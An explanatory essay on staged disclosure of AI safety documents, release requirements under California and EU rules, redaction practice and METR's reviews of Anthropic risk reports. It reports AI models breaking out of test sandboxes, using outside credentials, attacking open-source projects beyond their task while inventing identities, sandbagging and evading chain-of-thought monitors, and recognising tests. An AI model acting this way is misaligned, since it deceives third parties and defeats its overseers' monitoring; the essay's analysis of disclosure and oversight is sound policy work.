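# Staged public disclosure of AI safety documents and the enforcement of release requirements

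## What safety documents are, who reads them and what a release condition is

Companies that build AI models write safety documents to describe what the models can do, how the company tested them and what it does to keep them from causing harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, each write several kinds. Few readers see all of these documents, and even fewer see the complete versions. A government institute may get test results before a model goes on sale, the public may get an edited version on launch day, and a firm whose servers a model broke into may be the last to hear about it. Staged disclosure means releasing safety information to different readers at different times or in different detail. Some of these releases depend only on the developer's promise. Laws require others, and funders, customers and licensing offices can withhold money or permission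 until a document is released.

### The documents, in the order a developer produces them

A developer starts with a safety framework, its standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A framework works by setting capability thresholds. In Anthropic's, a model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

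Crossing a threshold should trigger a response from the developer. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI strengthened its protections as a result. A model at that level can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A reader who has the framework can work out what the developer has committed to do and later check whether a launch met those commitments.

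Safety documents also include evaluation results. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the usual methods as automated tests, which send the model harmful or misleading requests and score its answers, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get past its safeguards. Much of this work stays inside the companies. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops, so readers of any test score need to consider what the test could have caught.

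The developer publishes a selection of these results in a system card, a document that describes a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. Both names refer to the same model. Fable, the version for general use, has safeguards that block hazardous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. The chapters cover the framework's thresholds, cybersecurity, harmful requests, the model's behavior when using software tools, its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend), its welfare and its general capabilities.

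Readers can follow the reasoning from test to decision on biological weapons. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a set of virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. It met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and even the "low concern" mark requires all ten. Human testers disagreed about how much the model helped. Biology experts gave its help a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

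Anthropic concluded from this that the model may cross CB-1, and it applies the protections for that level. It decided that the model does not cross CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only a specialist would catch. It called this judgment somewhat uncertain and kept the previous model's expanded biology safeguards.

An outsider can check only part of that chain. Several of the CB-1 tests have stated cut-offs, but the CB-2 decision is a judgment based on mixed evidence. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the successor model's card, the blogger thezvi made the same complaint about the biology threshold, saying that readers need to know what higher number would have triggered it.

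A customer that wants to adopt an AI system can use its system card to decide whether the intended use is in scope, how often a person must check the output and which extra guardrails to add. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), written at the software company Red Hat, distinguishes a system card from a model card. A model card describes only the model, while a system card also covers the data, filters and interfaces around it. Developers do not use these terms consistently. Google publishes model cards and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes", which contain much the same information.

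A risk report is the developer's argued assessment of how much risk its models pose given the safeguards in place. Anthropic does not write one for every launch. Its August 2026 report covers all its models and the company's own actions as of 15 July, and each later system card explains what the new model changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, rates catastrophic risk from misalignment as "low" and refers readers back to the August report. To judge whether the company as a whole is running an acceptable risk, readers therefore need both documents, which are not always published together. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records corrections from 6 February, but the separate report on sabotage risk came out on 10 February, so readers had the card without the report for at least four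 days.

An incident report describes something that went wrong in testing or in use, including what the model did, whom it affected and how the developer responded. The Mythos 5.1 card, for example, reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment for the test, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues for collecting such reports because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, and someone therefore has to watch what happens after release. Incidents can also lead a developer to revisit its earlier documents. In 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

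### Who reads them

Regulators can inspect and punish, but the companies hold much of the expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing California's frontier AI law, SB 53, describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies get the power to verify the companies' claims. To verify them, a regulator needs the underlying evidence, including parts too hazardous to publish, early enough to act on and in a form it can compare between companies.

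Outside evaluators need the model more than they need any document. Anthropic gives them versions with and without its harmlessness training, because a refusal to answer a dangerous question reveals little about whether the model could have answered it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names three evaluators that tested the newer model before release: the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Frontier Design, and METR (a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by the UK institute and by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Since developers decide how much of these findings to print in their own cards, evaluators also need the freedom to publish for themselves, and Bommasani and colleagues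 recommend legal safe harbours for them.

Affected parties are the people and organisations harmed by a model's failures, whether or not they chose to use it. They need something short that applies to their own situation. For example, a firm that lets Mythos 5.1 work inside its network could use one comparison that Help Net Security highlighted from Anthropic's November results. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of them, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. That difference gives the firm a reason to upgrade, or at least to secure its credentials. A victim of an actual break-in needs to be told directly what the model reached, when, and what to do now, even if a 200-page card is available on a website.

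The public includes journalists, academics, voters and rival companies. It has no power to inspect anything, but it has many readers who can respond quickly. Two days after the release of Mythos 5.2, thezvi disputed Anthropic's decision that the model does not trigger its threshold for automated research. In its September cards, Anthropic had tied that threshold partly to a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. METR had just estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as high as 3. The comparison is imperfect because, by thezvi's own account, the estimate concerned a different internal model of similar ability, but it still makes a confident "no" hard to defend. Raising the objection took only one reader with access to both texts. To make such comparisons, the public needs the full published text at a stable address,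 with a record of changes.

### The five parts of a release requirement

A release requirement is any rule or promise that a stated document will reach stated readers by a stated time. Before anyone can judge whether a developer kept one, it has to settle five things:

1. **The document**, by its contents. A rule that asks for "a system card" and stops there lets the developer decide what a system card is.
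2. **The reader.** Filing a report with a government office does nothing for a customer unless the office passes it on.
3. **The deadline**, together with the event that starts the clock.
4. **The checker**, meaning whoever looks to see that the document arrived, on time and with everything in it.
5. **The consequence** if it did not.

In February 2026 Anthropic edited the Opus 4.6 card's description of an earlier commitment, changing "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models". The company said the new wording matched the original promise, and it listed the edit in the changelog so readers could compare the two versions. Adding "frontier" still narrows the set of models for which anyone can demand the document.

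A publication deadline needs a stated interval and starting event. In its September card, Anthropic promises to publish risk reports "regularly", but no one can call a report late unless the promise specifies an interval. The starting event matters because most system cards appear at public release, yet developers also use new models internally. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a chapter on that internal deployment. In a passage quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it is "deploying externally" that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. This wording leaves open whether an unreleased model met the threshold earlier, and a deadline that runs from public release would not help a reader find out.

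Late disclosure is worse for readers in AI than in most industries because models are replaced quickly. The models in Anthropic's September card were its newest Fable and Mythos models for ten weeks, until Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors on 9 November. A card published three months late would have described superseded models.

### Promise, duty and precondition

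Release requirements fall into three kinds, depending on the consequence of not publishing. A voluntary promise carries no formal penalty. An authority enforces a publication duty by punishing breaches, for example with a fine. A publication precondition requires the developer to publish before it receives a benefit, such as money, market access or an approval.

Larch, an invented company, plans to launch a model on 1 March. In late February the model gets a worrying score on a biology test. Larch needs until 20 March to repeat the test and write it up, and delaying the launch until then would cost it $10 million.

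Suppose first that Larch has only promised a system card with every launch. It launches on 1 March with a one-page summary and a note that the card will follow. Researchers notice, a few newspapers report it, and some customers ask questions. Larch pays in reputation, and how much it pays depends on how many people were watching. It can also rewrite the promise before the next launch. (Promises have one real advantage, which is that a developer can offer things no legislature has thought of yet.)

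Suppose that a statute requires the card by launch day, with a fine of $1 million. Larch can still launch without the card. A regulator would then have to notice the gap, open a case and prove it. If Larch puts the chance of that at one half, the expected fine is $500,000, against a gain of $10 million. In general, a fine *F* imposed with probability *p* deters a company that cares only about money if *p* × *F*, plus the harm to its reputation, exceeds what it gains by the breach. Leaving reputation aside, the fine would have to exceed $20 million to deter Larch. Larch could also break the rule less visibly by publishing a card on 1 March that leaves out the worrying test. The regulator would then have to find an omission in a document that was published on time.

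Finally, suppose a hospital network has agreed to pay Larch $12 million for the model, on condition that the card is public and the network's reviewer has found the biology results in it. On 1 March the condition is unmet, so the network keeps the money without anyone having to prove a breach. Delay, which favoured Larch under the duty, now postpones its payment, so Larch puts more staff on the card or moves the launch.

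The precondition also has weaknesses. It binds Larch only as far as Larch wants the contract, and the company can still sell to everyone else on 1 March. The reviewer has to check the card every time, and a slow review delays a good product. A network that badly wants the model may accept a card with too little detail. Once the network has paid in full, it has no payment left to withhold, so requiring an incident report in June would take either a duty or a later instalment. Requiring approval for the whole market would cover sales to other customers, but an authority would then have to catch and punish anyone who sold without approval, just as it would to enforce a duty.

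The same document can fall under more than one kind of requirement. Anthropic tests its models against the Responsible Scaling Policy, its own commitment, and against a Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets its obligations under SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. CB-1 and CB-2 appear in both. If a test result were missing from the card, the omission could break a promise to the public and could also breach the law, and different people would be entitled to act on each.

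### From model cards to binding law

Release requirements for AI began as proposals and promises. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in a paper posted in October 2018 and presented in January 2019. In July 2023 seven companies promised at the White House to publish reports on the capabilities and limits of their significant new models, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Binding law followed in August 2025, when the European Union's duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and Singer and colleagues report that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

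## Deciding who receives which document and when

A system card contains findings that different people need at different times. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers previously unknown flaws in a browser, simulated attacks on other people's software, and answers to health questions. If OpenAI released all of these findings to one audience on one date, some would reach the wrong people and others would arrive too late. It is easier to choose an audience for each finding and then assemble the documents.

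### From findings to readers

The person deciding who receives each document first lists the findings, one to a line, including unfavourable ones and unfinished tests. Beside each finding, they name someone who could act on it and the action that person would take. An entry such as "the maintainer can write a patch" identifies the reader and shows how much detail that reader needs, while "the public should know" is too vague to do either. They then consider who could misuse the finding and what those people would gain beyond what they already know.

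The reader, the level of detail and the date follow from those answers. A patch has to come before the technical details circulate, and a warning about the model's behaviour has to come before customers switch it on. Here is how the procedure would sort four findings from the Astra card:

| Finding | Who could act on it | Who could misuse it | Reader, detail and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working attacks | Maintainers, by writing patches | Anyone who reads the details before users install the patch | Maintainers: everything, at once. Public: the capability before release, the details after the patch |
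| In simulations, Astra attacked open-source software outside the scope of its task | Software maintainers, by checking contributions from new accounts; customers, by stating the scope | Few people, since the finding describes behaviour and gives no usable method | Public: full results and test settings, before release |
| When told to, Astra can do badly in a test on purpose without a monitor noticing | Evaluators and regulators, by giving less weight to reassuring scores | Users who want to evade monitoring | Evaluators and regulators: prompts and transcripts, before release. Public: detection rates, by release |
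| Up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyber tasks | Customers who monitor the model through those summaries, by adding another check | Users who want to escape a customer's monitoring | Customers: the rate and the affected service, before they switch the model on |

OpenAI reported the browser flaws to the maintainers and published how long Astra took to exploit them, but withheld the product names and the mechanics of the attack. Astra took 29 hours to break a build that lacked some of the browser's usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI was also fairly open about a problem with monitoring Astra. When it told Astra to score badly on a set of dangerous-capability questions and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught this less than 11% of the time. The same monitor caught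 nearly all such cases in Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A reader who needs less detail doesn't always need a separate document. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public database of about 100,000 test results with one view for researchers and another for policy staff, both drawing on the same records. Their audit found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the developers had filled in none of those settings and the outside groups had filled in 16.6%. The data cover only public benchmark results, so they do not show what developers send to regulators in private. Still, a plan that promises evaluators "the full results" should list the prompts and settings by name.

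### Publishing early and publishing late

The argument for publishing early is that a finding is useful only to readers who can still act on it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. It had come to that conclusion only the night before. OpenAI said it published so quickly because the public and the security community should know about a possible shift in capabilities. Network operators could bring forward their repairs, and outsiders could ask about safeguards while OpenAI could still change them.

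But early findings are often vague. The August post contained no test scores, so a network operator had nothing specific to fix. People would also soon ignore a company that raised several false alarms. The remedy is to label the finding as preliminary and say when a firmer answer will come. OpenAI labeled its finding as preliminary but gave no date, and it confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later.

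Delay is easiest to justify for unpatched flaws, because publishing the details would help attackers. That risk justifies withholding the details until maintainers have fixed the problem, but it is a weak reason for hiding a model's ability to find such flaws. The delay also needs a deadline, in case a maintainer never writes the patch.

A developer may also want more time to get the results right. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did not complete its tests of how well people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test. But waiting for better results protects customers only if the developer also delays the launch. Once people are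 using the model, a preliminary figure with its limitations stated is more useful to them than no figure, and the developer can record any correction in a change log, as OpenAI did.

Competition is a further reason for delay. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that disclosing how a company divides its computing power could alert rivals to a new model well before release. Rivals that saw a sudden shift towards internal research might speed up their own. For some of this information, the paper suggests telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay. Such a delay seems right for information about business strategy, but a rival gains much less from learning that a model attacks open-source projects in tests.

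A developer can usually publish a document's conclusion early and hold back some of the details, because most of these reasons for delay concern the details and most of the value of early publication comes from the conclusion.

### The order of recipients in California and the European Union

Existing laws already fix part of the order. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large frontier developers must also publish their safety frameworks. California's Office of Emergency Services receives a confidential summary, normally quarterly, of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Charnock and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act also requires confidential quarterly summaries.

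Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the regulator, the EU's AI Office, receives a model report, and the public gets a summary. The report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models.

These arrangements matter most for a model that a company uses but has not released. In California, the public report is not due until deployment, so until then the emergency office may be the only outside reader of any risk assessment. That office may still learn little, because SB 53 does not specify which facts about internal use a summary must include. According to Charnock and colleagues, the European code has the same gap.

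### What to disclose about models in internal use

Charnock and colleagues at MATS Research try to fill that gap. Their paper proposes questions for developers about models that do "privileged" work inside a company, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models. This includes models that customers can also use. The questions cover capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

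The questions about capabilities cover how the company's internal models relate to its public ones, where the internal models are ahead, how they score on a few research and programming benchmarks, and what share of the company's computing power goes to running them. The answers would let outsiders notice a jump in ability before release and estimate how quickly the company is automating its own research. But they could also expose the company's strategy, and the benchmarks are expensive to run well. The paper's solution is for the company to publish rounded or relative figures and give the exact ones to regulators or to reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements.

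On usage, a developer would report which tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), and what share of the changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews. A reader can use this to judge how far an internal accident might spread. For example, a model could pass faults on to its successor if few people check its changes to the training pipeline. Publishing the answers might reveal proprietary methods, so the public would get only a general description of the tasks. The developer might also be criticized for weak oversight. Charnock and colleagues admit that confidentiality cannot remove this risk, because a regulator may also object to weak oversight and so has a reason to ask about it.

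Disclosing safety mitigations means describing the monitors and other safeguards, the attempts to defeat them and the models' scores on tests for misalignment. Outside experts can then find weaknesses. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But an attacker or a misaligned model could use the same description to get past the safeguards. The paper therefore treats general training methods as mostly safe to publish and proposes sending the details of specific monitors to trusted reviewers.

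A fair amount can still be public. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how the company's monitors pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. It also gives the company's 30-minute target for raising an alert and reports that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

Governance covers who may use the models, which uses the company forbids, how staff report problems and how often the company revises its rules. Outsiders could check, for instance, whether the company has considered that a model might change its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). A company that expects to publish its failings may stop looking for them. It may also excuse its own rules by pointing to a competitor's weaker ones. Confidential review helps with the first problem but does little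 about the second.

A developer unwilling to answer everything could start with the four questions that Charnock and colleagues consider most useful for the least risk:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how will it respond to them?
- Where do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of the public ones?
- Which safety mitigations are in place?
- What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

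They recommend a new report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They prefer a standalone report to a chapter in a system card because the chapter may leave out internal work unrelated to the model being launched. For example, the Astra card's chapter on internal deployment is a few paragraphs long, almost entirely about safeguards, and does not give the share of pipeline changes that people review or how long Astra works unsupervised.

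The proposal draws on earlier research and its authors' judgement, and they did not test whether regulators would act on the answers. They concede that outsiders can hardly verify such a report without access to the models, but they expect little deliberate deception because a published framework leaves a written record that others can hold against the company. This is less reassuring for the confidential summaries, which only the regulator can compare with later events. Direct access is a better check, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

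### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

The Astra launch shows how staged disclosure works when it is mostly voluntary. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was already tightening its controls when Astra's test results came in. OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026) two days before the release, then a safety overview and the full card on release day.

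| Date | What the public learned | What others knew or were still finding out |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out the Critical level and has paused some internal work on Astra | OpenAI has early scores and plans tests by government agencies and safety organisations |
| 18 August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run is still on hold | OpenAI is still gathering evidence on the rating |
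| 1 September | Astra is Critical; it broke into a hardened browser and operating system in tests | OpenAI is reporting two further flaws, from a separate test, to the maintainers |
| 3 September | Astra is out, with a system card that includes findings by AISI and Apollo | AISI is still testing whether Astra behaves differently when it suspects a simulation |
| 28 September | AISI's own post compares Astra with earlier models | Nobody has established how often Astra would do the same outside a simulation |

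The public had 27 days' notice that Astra might be dangerous if attackers used it, but much less warning about how Astra might behave on its own. The 1 September post gave encouraging results about Astra's own behaviour, including a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. The post also listed monitoring of Astra's chain of thought, its written reasoning, among the safeguards. OpenAI did not disclose until release day that this reasoning had become less likely to reveal misbehaviour, and that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers pushed it to. Customers who got access that day had no earlier warning of these problems.

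AISI's main finding followed a similar path. AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside software projects, in some cases inventing identities to deceive their developers. When AISI stated more clearly that the internet was off limits, the number fell to 2 in 500. Astra often asked for permission first, but it sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply. OpenAI published these results in the card, so it must have known them by release. The card gave no figures for earlier models on the same test.

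AISI published that comparison on 28 September, 25 days after the release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The count in the card works out to 12%. The two figures may come from different sets of runs, so the higher one does not mean the model got worse in September.

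Sol's figure matters more. On release day, readers had OpenAI's assurance that Astra was better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. On AISI's test, Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both could be right, because the tests in OpenAI's 1 September post emphasised explicit restrictions, while Astra did worst on AISI's test when the instructions did not mention the internet. The practical lesson for customers is to spell out the scope of every task. On 3 September, the card included the numbers behind that lesson but not the warning that upgrading from Sol might make the problem worse.

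Open-source maintainers, the people such attacks would hit, were in an even weaker position because they had no particular reason to read Astra's card and relied on a third party to notice the finding. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security company's blog post, reported the finding from the card and explained why it concerned them. OpenAI or AISI could have sent maintainers a one-page version on the day of release.

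Some information came too late to influence the launch, including AISI's comparison with earlier models, any follow-up on whether Astra was reacting to the simulation, and every outside criticism of the card. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the card that seeing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that Astra was reliable across settings. Customers would have found that caution useful six days earlier. If AISI's first numbers were ready by 1 September, OpenAI could also have published them with the Critical rating, giving outsiders two days to ask how Sol had done.

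On 1 December, 89 days after GPT-6 Astra became public, AISI reported that the model and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important limits on the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a network error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

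The British prime minister saw the December findings before publication, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on digital security, published guidance for organisations alongside the technical results, so a network manager could start work without reading AISI's report. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that the centre told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, fix vulnerabilities within hours and take offline any old systems they can no longer patch.

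## Redacting a document and having the full text checked

A developer that publishes a conclusion and holds back the details decides for itself what to cut. A reader of the public version can't tell whether a missing sentence would have helped an attacker or merely embarrassed the company. Careful redaction reduces that doubt by leaving enough text to check the conclusion, but someone outside the company has to read the full text to remove it.

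### What SB 53 lets a developer cut

SB 53 lets a frontier developer redact the documents it publishes under the law when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also allows redactions that other laws require. The clause covers only published documents, not answers given to an investigator, such as OpenAI's redacted replies to California's subpoenas.

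Allowing only "necessary" redactions sets a fairly strict standard. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable care to keep secret. Publishing a poor safety score may hurt sales, but that doesn't give the score the kind of value the definition covers. Public safety justifies redacting a dangerous method, much as it justifies withholding details of an unpatched software flaw, but it rarely justifies redacting the model's test score.

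A developer that redacts a document must describe the character of the redaction and justify it in the published version. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. The description only has to be as detailed as the reason for secrecy permits. The statute does not require the developer to mark each cut where it occurs, so a company could argue that one general note covers a whole document.

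The redaction clause also names nobody outside the company to read the full text. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them to answer opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By contrast, the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025, and later amended, required developers to give state officials unredacted safety protocols on request, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). ZwillGen also warned developers in California that excessive redaction could undercut their disclosures.

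In California, a large developer may not need to redact much, because its transparency report only has to summarize its risk assessments and their results. If a summary leaves out a bad result, the developer has arguably redacted nothing and so doesn't have to explain the omission. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anyone drafting a new requirement should therefore first list what the document must contain. If the list includes "the result of every biology test", leaving one out counts as a redaction that the developer has to justify.

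### How to make a cut

1. Mark the passage. Cut the smallest piece that would do harm, usually a name or a method, and leave a numbered gap where it was.
2. State the ground, and who could misuse the passage. A reader can dispute "public safety: tells a novice how to fix a failed production step", but can do nothing with "sensitive".
3. Write a substitute that describes the missing information and keeps every number on which the conclusion depends. If a number is itself the secret, give a range or say which side of the threshold it falls on.
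4. Log the cut. The log holds the original words, the ground, the substitute, the name of whoever approved it and a date for reconsidering it.
5. Give the full text and the log to an independent reader, who reports publicly whether the cuts were justified and whether any of them would change a reader's mind.

The third step takes the most work. The substitute should keep the test settings as well as the scores. The database built by Reuel and colleagues checks for settings such as the prompt template and the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers. Publishing these settings rarely helps an attacker, and nobody can repeat the test without them.

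Suppose that Larch, the invented company with the worrying biology result, has written this paragraph for its system card:

> Sixty biology graduates each had two days to write a plan for producing agent K. Thirty used the model with its safeguards off, and 30 used only web search. Specialists passed 12 plans from the first group and 6 from the second. Our framework requires extra safeguards if the model raises the pass rate by more than 15 percentage points. Most of the gain came at step 7, where the model replaced method P with method Q. We therefore added a filter, which blocked 485 of 500 test requests. The other 15 all used disguise R.

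An honest public version changes only three details:

> Sixty biology graduates each had two days to write a plan for producing a dangerous pathogen [cut 1]. Thirty used the model with its safeguards off, and 30 used only web search. Specialists passed 12 plans from the first group and 6 from the second. Our framework requires extra safeguards if the model raises the pass rate by more than 15 percentage points. Most of the gain came at one production step, where the model corrected a common mistake [cut 2]. We therefore added a filter, which blocked 485 of 500 test requests. The other 15 all used the same disguise [cut 3].

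Larch prints the grounds below the paragraph and copies them into its log:

| Cut | Ground | Who could misuse it | When Larch reconsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name of the pathogen | Public safety | Someone choosing which weapon to attempt | At the next yearly review |
| 2. The step and the correction | Public safety | Someone whose own attempt has failed there | At the next yearly review |
| 3. The disguise | Public safety | Any user who wants to get past the filter | When Larch has fixed the filter |

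A reader can still check the conclusion. The pass rate was 40% with the model and 20% without it, a gain of 20 points, which is above the threshold of 15. Because Larch kept the group sizes, the reader can also calculate the uncertainty. With 30 people in each group, a standard 95% interval runs from about −3 to +43 points. The true gain could be zero or well above 20 points, so a larger study would be worth asking for. The filter missed 3% of the requests.

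Now suppose that Larch wants to hide the result:

> Biology graduates took part in a controlled study of the model's effect on planning tasks. [Redacted: trade secrets.] As a precaution, we added a filter, which blocked the great majority of test requests. [Redacted: public safety.]

This version labels its cuts and gives lawful grounds for them, but readers can no longer find out that the model crossed a threshold. "As a precaution" also suggests that Larch chose to add the filter, when its own framework required it. A regulator might struggle to prove that any one sentence is false. The ground for the first cut is easier to challenge, because a rival could learn almost nothing about how to build a model from the number of people who passed a test. Even then, the regulator would have to suspect that a bad number was missing, whereas an independent reader who had seen the first paragraph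 would know within a minute.

### What METR saw and disputed

The best evidence on outside reading comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. These began with a trial in 2025, when Anthropic wrote a report on sabotage risk, the risk that its models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic described the exercise as practice for possible future obligations. It released the report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), with an internal review and METR's review.

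METR had the full report, the redacted version, the internal review and some sample test data. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgement would depend on. One concerned training pressure on the model's chain of thought. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, which makes monitors that read its reasoning less useful. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic seems to have believed its first answer, so honesty alone would not have kept the mistake out of the published report.

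METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models, and by publication it had interviewed only one employee to test the checklist answers.

METR judged the cuts by four questions that suit any independent reviewer: what kind of material the developer removed, whether the stated reasons hold, whether the developer's interest in secrecy outweighs the public's interest in knowing, and whether a cut affects the reviewer's own disagreements with the report. In the trial, METR found the cuts reasonable but asked Anthropic to summarize what it had removed about the differences between its models, which METR considered the only redacted material that mattered to its assessment. Anthropic added a substitute for that material.

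The next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five redactions. Anthropic labeled four of them "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR would have labeled the fifth redaction "public safety and operational security", and thought Anthropic could release part of another passage with little downside. None of this had much influence on METR's conclusions. The mislabeled passage would matter more under SB 53, because the law does not allow redactions for commercial sensitivity alone.

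METR had larger objections to the evidence that Anthropic left in the report. It objected that Opus 4.6 might recognize when it was being tested and behave better, which would weaken the tests of its alignment. It also found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do on its own. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

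METR's sharpest criticism concerned the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace its entry-level researchers, and its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The report stated that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Five had initially given answers that suggested it did, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR learned only from private correspondence that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic counted this missing answer as a "no".

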